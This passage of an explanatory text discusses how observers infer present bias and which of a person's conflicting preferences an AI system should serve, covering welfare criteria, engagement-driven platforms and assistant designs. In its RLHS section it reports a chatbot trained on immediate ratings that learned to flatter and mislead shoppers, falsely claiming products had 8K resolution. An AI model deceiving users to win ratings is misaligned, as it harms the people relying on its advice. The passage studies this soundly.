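The assumption of shared rewards is also hard to satisfy. The student with log-odds of −3 might have γ = 0.9 like the other student but care less about the exam, valuing it at 5.6. Experts who treat similar patients under the same guidelines may want much the same outcomes, but people choosing how to spend their evenings probably don't.

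### Telling present bias from patience

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds another unknown, β, which is hard to infer in the job example. Suppose a worker has β = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and an effort of 3, and values the payment at 10. The log-odds of accepting are 1, 0.2 and −0.44 for payments after one, two and three steps. An otherwise identical worker who has no present bias but values the payment at only 5 has the same log-odds at every delay, because β × 10 = 5.

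Asking the workers to commit themselves one step before the job separates them. The effort then also lies in the future, so β reduces it as well. The present-biased worker's log-odds rise to

−0.4 × 3 + 0.32 × 10 = 2,

while those of the other worker fall to −0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 5 = 0.8. An exponential discounter's log-odds are always closer to zero in advance than on the day, since discounting shrinks the whole comparison.

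Field data rarely include such advance choices, so economists have tried using exclusion restrictions instead. Fang and Wang (2015) used them to study why women skip mammograms, in a model that allowed for present bias and partial naivety, and found evidence of both. Abbring and Daljord later argued in a published comment that the main identification claim had no implications for the model and that its proof was incorrect and incomplete. The estimates may still be right, but Fang and Wang had not proved that their data could distinguish them from other estimates.

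Abbring and Daljord returned to the question with Fedor Iskhakov in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which covers only sophisticated people. With two periods of data, an observer can learn at most the product βδ, because that is the weight a person gives to the next period. With three periods and two exclusion restrictions, the observer can usually narrow β and δ down to a finite number of pairs. In the paper's simulations, however, β and δ are hard to estimate separately, even though their product is easy to estimate, because they affect behaviour in nearly the same way. Even in the simpler job example, 1,000 choices at each of the three delays would give an estimate of δ with a standard error of about 0.18.

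Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov conclude that researchers should look for preference reversals more directly. They think Fang and Wang's model may still be identified, despite the faulty proof.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that changes in behaviour over time can identify β, δ and the rewards of a sophisticated person in a problem with a fixed end. This requires some limit on how rewards change from one date to the next, because otherwise different rewards on each date could explain any pattern. Levy and Schiraldi study choices in which past behaviour affects present rewards or options, as with habits, and find that this dependence can identify both exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

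### What the timing of a single task reveals

Heidhues and Strack (2021) show that an observer can learn very little about present bias from when people complete a single task, even if they finish just before the deadline, as procrastinators would. In their model, the net benefit of doing the task varies randomly from day to day, and the observer does not know its distribution. If people become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, any β and δ can explain the pattern, whether people are sophisticated or fully naive.

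Suppose people have two days to do a task. On the first day 20% do it, and on the second day 60% of the rest do. Each day, the benefit of doing the task is large with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.4, and negative with probability 0.4. On the second day, people do the task whenever the benefit is positive. If the benefit is 1 on the first day, they should wait when β times the expected benefit of tomorrow's opportunity is greater than 1 (taking δ as 1).

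If the large benefit is 5, tomorrow's opportunity is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, so someone with β = 1 waits rather than take a benefit of 1 today. If the large benefit is 30, tomorrow's opportunity is worth 6.4. Someone with β = 0.2 values that at 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28 and also waits. Both explanations predict completion rates of 20% and 60%, so the late finishers may have been waiting for a convenient day.

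Econometricians avoid this result by assuming that people's hidden reasons follow a known distribution, usually the extreme value distribution. Their estimates of the discount factor depend heavily on that assumption. Abbring and Daljord report a finding by Norets and Tang that, in a related model, every discount factor fits the data if the observer assumes almost nothing about the distribution.

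### Commitment contracts as evidence

Paying to restrict one's own later choices is more direct evidence of time inconsistency, because an exponential discounter with correct beliefs would gain nothing from the restriction, whatever their rewards.

In the earlier gym example, a sophisticated member with k = 1 signs a contract with a penalty of 2 for paying and then staying away. If the member strictly prefers this contract to having no penalty, an observer who knows the rewards can also infer that k is between 0.875 and 1.14. A member with a lower k would exercise without the penalty and gain nothing from it, while the penalty would be too small to make someone with a higher k exercise.

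An observer who doesn't know the benefit of exercise can infer from the signature only that the member expects a reversal. A member with k = 3 and a benefit of 60, twice the original, would also sign. Commitment is therefore clearer evidence of sophistication than of how steeply someone discounts.

A refusal is much harder to interpret. The member may have no present bias or may be naive, or their bias may be too strong for the penalty to help. They may also want to stay flexible. Suppose there is a chance q that an injury will prevent the member with k = 1 from exercising, and that the gym charges the penalty regardless. The contract is then worth

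−1 + (1−q) × 2 − q × 1 = 1 − 3q

at the start, so the member refuses if q is above 1/3, despite being both present-biased and sophisticated. Low demand for commitment is therefore poor evidence that present bias is rare.

Acceptance can also mislead, because some people sign a contract they misunderstand or sign to please whoever offers it. Researchers can check for this by offering a contract that penalises going to the gym. If nearly as many people accept it as accepted the original, acceptance of the original did not measure a wish to exercise more.

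### Costs and assumptions

Each kind of observation replaces the missing information with an assumption, and some are much cheaper to collect than others.

| Observation | Practical cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Same action with different delays | Requires natural variation or an experiment, often with three or more delays | The immediate reward is the same each time |
| One person in changed environments | Someone has to make the changes and tell the person about them | The person's rewards stay the same |
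| Several people with different horizons | Low if records already exist | Everyone has the same rewards |
| Choices in advance and on the day | Two decisions about each task, with a real chance that the early one is binding | Nothing else relevant changes in between |
| Offers of commitment | Low, but many people may refuse | People understand the contract and expect it to work |
| Separate measurement of time preferences | A few minutes of questions for each person | The measured discount function applies to the behaviour of interest |

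An observer can measure someone's discount function separately and put it straight into an IRL algorithm. But a function measured with a monetary price list may not predict well how that person discounts exercise, because present bias for money was almost uncorrelated with present bias for effort in the experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger.

A better approach is to vary the delay of the reward the observer wants to know about, but this is often impossible. A gym could pay members one, two or three weeks after each visit and learn how steeply they discount the payment. It could not make them fit three weeks sooner, so it would still have to assume that they discount fitness in the same way.

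## Which preferences to serve when a person's choices conflict over time

Suppose an observer has worked out a gym member's rewards and discounting exactly. The member has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and each visit takes an effort of 16 that day and brings a benefit of 30 the next day. On the day, a visit is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the member would rather rest. A day or more in advance, it is worth 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 7, so the member would rather go. An assistant that runs the member's calendar has to follow one of these rankings. More data can't determine which one it should follow, because each ranking correctly describes what the member prefers at the time of the evaluation.

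Standard welfare economics does not determine which preferences to serve when a person's choices conflict over time. It assumes that each person is the best judge of their own well-being and judges by a single stable set of preferences (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018, *Behavioral Public Economics*). A person with conflicting choices has two sets, so deferring to their own judgment no longer picks out one action.

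### Treating present bias as an error

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, accept that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but they argue for "long-run utility", which evaluates a person's choices with β set to 1. The visit is then worth 14, so the assistant should book it. This criterion gives an answer in every case, and it matches how the member weighs any two future days against each other.

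It is less clear what to correct when someone discounts hyperbolically. The further ahead they plan, the less an extra delay matters to them, so if they plan far enough ahead, even a delay of decades hardly matters. Under the long-run view, taken literally, an effort of 29 now would be worth making for a benefit of 30 in forty years. Few people would want that trade, even when planning as far ahead as they ever do.

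A deeper objection is that the member's choices conflict but don't show which side is mistaken. Bernheim's lecture slides *Behavioral Public Economics* (2011) list several readings of the same behaviour, each with different implications for welfare. One is the usual "present bias". Another is "intellectualization bias", in which the mistake is in the advance plan, perhaps because effort seems abstract until the day comes. The member might also consist of two selves who bargain, or of a series of selves who each have a claim. Calling β a bias assumes the first of these readings.

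### Counting the view from every moment

The early literature on present bias instead used a Pareto criterion, under which one plan is better than another if the person prefers it at some point and never prefers the other. For a single visit, this criterion gives no answer, because the member prefers to go when planning ahead but prefers to rest on the day.

The Pareto criterion works better for habits. Suppose the member can exercise on each of the next 30 days or on none of them. On the first day, the habit is worth −1 for today's visit and 7 for each of the other 29, for a total of 202. On the last day it is worth 29, because the member also enjoys the benefit of the previous day's visit. The member therefore prefers the habit on all 30 days. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the Pareto criterion and long-run utility often agree in this way, and they expect economists to settle on long-run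 utility as the best single criterion.

The agreement does not extend to when the member should start. Today the member prefers starting tomorrow, by a margin of 1. Tomorrow they will wish they had started today, because they would then be receiving a benefit of 30. The Pareto criterion does not rank the two options, so an assistant that allowed anything the criterion did not rule out could postpone the first visit every morning.

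A simpler way to respect each self is to do whatever the person chooses when the moment comes. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the best case for deferring to choices. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. If someone picks a yellow box because they misremember that it contains bananas, their indirect judgment is wrong, but their taste in fruit is not mistaken. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors in indirect judgments and none in direct ones. On this view, an analyst who thinks that people care too much about resting today disagrees with them but has not shown that they are making an error.

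A naive gym member who stays at home knowing exactly what exercise is like, and what it brings, makes no mistake by Bernheim's standard. But they did make one when they bought the membership, because they wrongly expected to use it. An analyst applying this standard would therefore disregard the purchase, whereas one taking the long-run view would disregard the decision to stay at home.

A sophisticated member doesn't make this mistake. If they would sign a binding contract today and refuse to exercise tomorrow, both choices are well informed, so a rule of deferring to well-informed choices supports both.

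### Acting only where the rankings agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose accepting such conflicts. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim's later version sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, then applies this rule to the rest. If the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

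The gym visit is similarly worth between −1 and 14, measured in rewards on the day. If a friend's company made it more enjoyable by 2, the member would want to go both in advance and on the day, so the assistant could book it. If the visit became more unpleasant by 15, the member would want to stay at home at both times. The rule thus gives the assistant a reason to look for ways to make the two rankings agree, such as inviting the friend.

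The rule gives the least guidance when the conflict is greatest. At β = 0.9, the visit would be worth between 11 and 14, and the assistant could book it without a friend. At β = 0.5, the range includes zero, so the rule doesn't determine whether the member should go.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise a similar objection to a rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems that can change what people want. The rule permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend doing nothing. For the gym member, doing nothing on the day means staying at home, which the present-biased ranking favours. If the class were already booked and cancelling took some trouble, doing nothing would favour the earlier ranking,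 so the rule leaves the outcome to whoever sets the default.

### Asking the person on reflection

The assistant could also ask the member which ranking they endorse. Bernheim doubts that such questions are a better guide than choices, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. In his example, a guest at a party says she would be happier with wine but takes a soda because she has to drive home. A broader question, such as one about life satisfaction, may remind people of everything that matters to them, but it doesn't determine how much weight they give to each part.

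He also suspects that people often construct an overall ranking only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. In those cases, there would be no single "true preference" to infer, even with a perfect method.

Reflection also happens at a particular time. If the guest drinks the wine and says she wishes she could stop drinking so much, Bernheim takes this to mean that she would choose soda if she could commit herself in advance. Asking her then only restates the conflict between the choice she would make in advance and the one she made when offered the wine.

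In Kanwal and Tran's sketch of how an AI system should treat changing preferences, a policy is admissible only if it leaves the person sufficiently satisfied when they look back with their final preferences. This test would catch regret that a momentary choice does not reveal. But looking back can distort judgment too, because the effort is over while the benefit may continue. If people gave past effort half its weight, they would approve of an effort of 50 for a benefit of 30. A system could also earn approval by changing what the person wants, so Kanwal and Tran include limits on manipulation.

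### Paternalism and the choice of a moment

Critics of the long-run view call it paternalistic because it overrules what an informed adult wants now. The usual reply is that following momentary choices also overrules something the person wants. If a gym member wants to exercise tomorrow, an assistant that obeys only the choice she makes on the day overrules that wish whenever she decides to skip.

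Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows how arbitrary the choice of which preference to serve can be. Suppose a planner chooses whatever the person would choose in the planner's place. An assistant following this rule would book the class if it filled in the calendar the night before, but not if it did so that morning. Bernheim finds it peculiar that the planner's timing should matter, particularly since the person may not know when the planner decided.

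Methods for training AI systems also favour people's preferences at particular moments. Kanwal and Tran, following Carroll and colleagues, note that inverse reinforcement learning prioritises the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task. Training on human ratings prioritises people's evaluations after an interaction, and recommender systems prioritise immediate engagement.

The reply shows that deference to momentary choices needs a justification, but it does not show that the long-run view is right. Overruling anyone is also risky in practice, because an assistant rarely knows β and can easily mistake a person who dislikes exercise for one who discounts its benefits. Letting people bind themselves is safer in this respect. O'Donoghue and Rabin find in *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods* that taxing harmful goods and returning the money to consumers can generally improve welfare, but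 that "sin licences", which make people decide in advance how much they will consume, are sometimes better. A licence still gives the earlier choice authority over the later one, but the consumer chooses the limit.

The law sometimes requires an adviser to look beyond what a client agrees to. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how AI systems could meet the duties of loyalty and care that doctors, lawyers and trustees owe. Such a system would have to serve people's best interests rather than rely on their consent, because consent is often uninformed and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to obtain it. Trustees who invest money can follow the "prudent investor rule", which is based on accepted portfolio theory. No comparable standard exists for weighing an evening's rest against later fitness, so a duty to serve the gym member's best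 interests would not settle which ranking to follow.

### When more engagement makes a user worse off

Online platforms face this problem on a large scale, because they infer what users want mostly from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to help its users but observes only how long they stay.

Each user has two decision systems. After each item, such as a post or a video, the impulsive "system 1" continues automatically with probability p. Otherwise the forward-looking "system 2" decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the average session lasts

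1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

items, and its value to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wants, and the second covers those the user consumes only because system 1 keeps going. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Average session | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer (q = 0.929, p = 0) | 14 items | 7 |
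| Harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.833) | 15 items | 0 |
| Any harder (q = 0.9, p above 0.833) | No visits | 0 |

In the second and third rows the platform sees the same increase in engagement, although one user is better off than before and the other is worse off. If the platform can only change how hard its content is to stop, maximising engagement reduces the user's welfare to exactly zero. Making the content harder still to stop causes the user to quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

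Content that is harder to stop is not always worse. Suppose that v also rises with p, as 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare then peaks at 6 when p = 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Engagement peaks when p = 0.9, where sessions last almost 19 items and welfare is again zero. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher welfare up to p = 0.5 and lower welfare beyond it.

The model assumes sophisticated users, who foresee how long they will stay. In the table's example, a naive user who ignored system 1 would keep visiting at p = 0.9, consuming 19 items and losing 4 on each visit, so no sudden departure would warn the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues also settle the question of welfare by assumption, treating system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. If system 1's enjoyment counted too, some of the longer sessions would be improvements.

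Field experiments give some support to the idea that how much people use a platform can be a poor guide to their welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook reported higher well-being, though they also followed the news less. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people use such platforms exactly as much as is good for them. But they rely on self-reports of the kind Bernheim questions, and they do not show that present bias is the cause. People may also misjudge how they will feel without Facebook, or stay because their friends do.

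### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually give these ratings before seeing what the advice leads to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the ratings come after a simulated outcome instead.

The main task was shopping advice. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot which of three products has it. A larger language model simulated the customers and gave the feedback, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. In one condition, the simulated customer judged the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In the other, it first learned whether the purchase met its needs. The customer's true utility was −1 for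 an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers and mislead them. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true utility fell to −0.71. A chatbot trained this way said that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave an average rating of only 0.41, but a true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate.

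Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use another small chatbot, trained in one of the two ways. The participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
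| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people much worse off. But the participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, so the study can't show how well the method would serve people's own goals.

The experiment is also about mistaken predictions, not discounting. Each customer wanted the same thing before and after the purchase and was wrong only about which product would provide it. In Bernheim's terms, hindsight corrected an indirect judgment. The gym member who stays at home has predicted the outcome correctly, so showing them a simulation of it may not change their mind. If they rated the visit only after the benefit arrived, they would probably approve of it, but the designer would have chosen that later point of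 view for them.

Raters who judge in hindsight must also see enough of what follows. Liang and colleagues assume exponential discounting and prove that when raters see N further steps, their comparison of two policies is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 90 times the range after 10 steps and falls below the range only after about 460. A rating given before most of the consequences have arrived has much the same fault as an assumed horizon that is too short.

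### A machine that plans around temptation

In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) designed an assistant for a time-inconsistent person, using a version of the restaurant grid from Evans and colleagues. Like Alice in that example, the person is tempted by doughnuts. They ask a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant.

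At each step the car proposes a move, and the person either lets it happen or takes over, which requires some effort. They take over only if their hyperbolic values at that moment rate their own best move above the car's by more than this effort. The car is given the person's rewards but has to infer their discount rate k and how much effort taking over requires. It assigns probabilities to a grid of possible values and updates them after each step, based on whether the person took over.

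The earlier lunch example shows why a detour can help. With k = 7.5, the cafe is worth 0.31 at the start by the short path and 0.25 by the detour, a difference of only 0.06. One step from the doughnuts on the short path, the doughnuts are worth 1.18 and the cafe 0.81, a difference of 0.37. If taking over from the car requires an effort of 0.2, the person will accept the detour at the start, but on the short path they will take over and stop for doughnuts.

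In simulations with k = 7.5, the result depended on this effort:

- At 0.01, the person took over whenever they disagreed, and the car could not keep them from the doughnuts.
- At 0.21, the car first tried the short path, and the person took over. In later episodes it made a detour two steps longer, which the person accepted.
- At 0.4 or more, the person let the car take the shortest path past the shop.

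The car improves the person's result as measured by the undiscounted sum of rewards, the standard that Çelikok and colleagues chose. This standard is a version of the long-run view, which they assume in the simulation and do not test. In the story, the person's request for help with eating healthily gives the car some authority to side with the earlier preference. Without such a request, the detour would be harder to defend, especially if the car did not explain it.

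The design also depends on the car being given the correct rewards. If the person takes over near the doughnut shop, the car can only infer that they discount steeply or find it easy to take over. It would infer the same about someone who had come to like doughnuts more than vegan food, and would learn to steer them away from the lunch they wanted.
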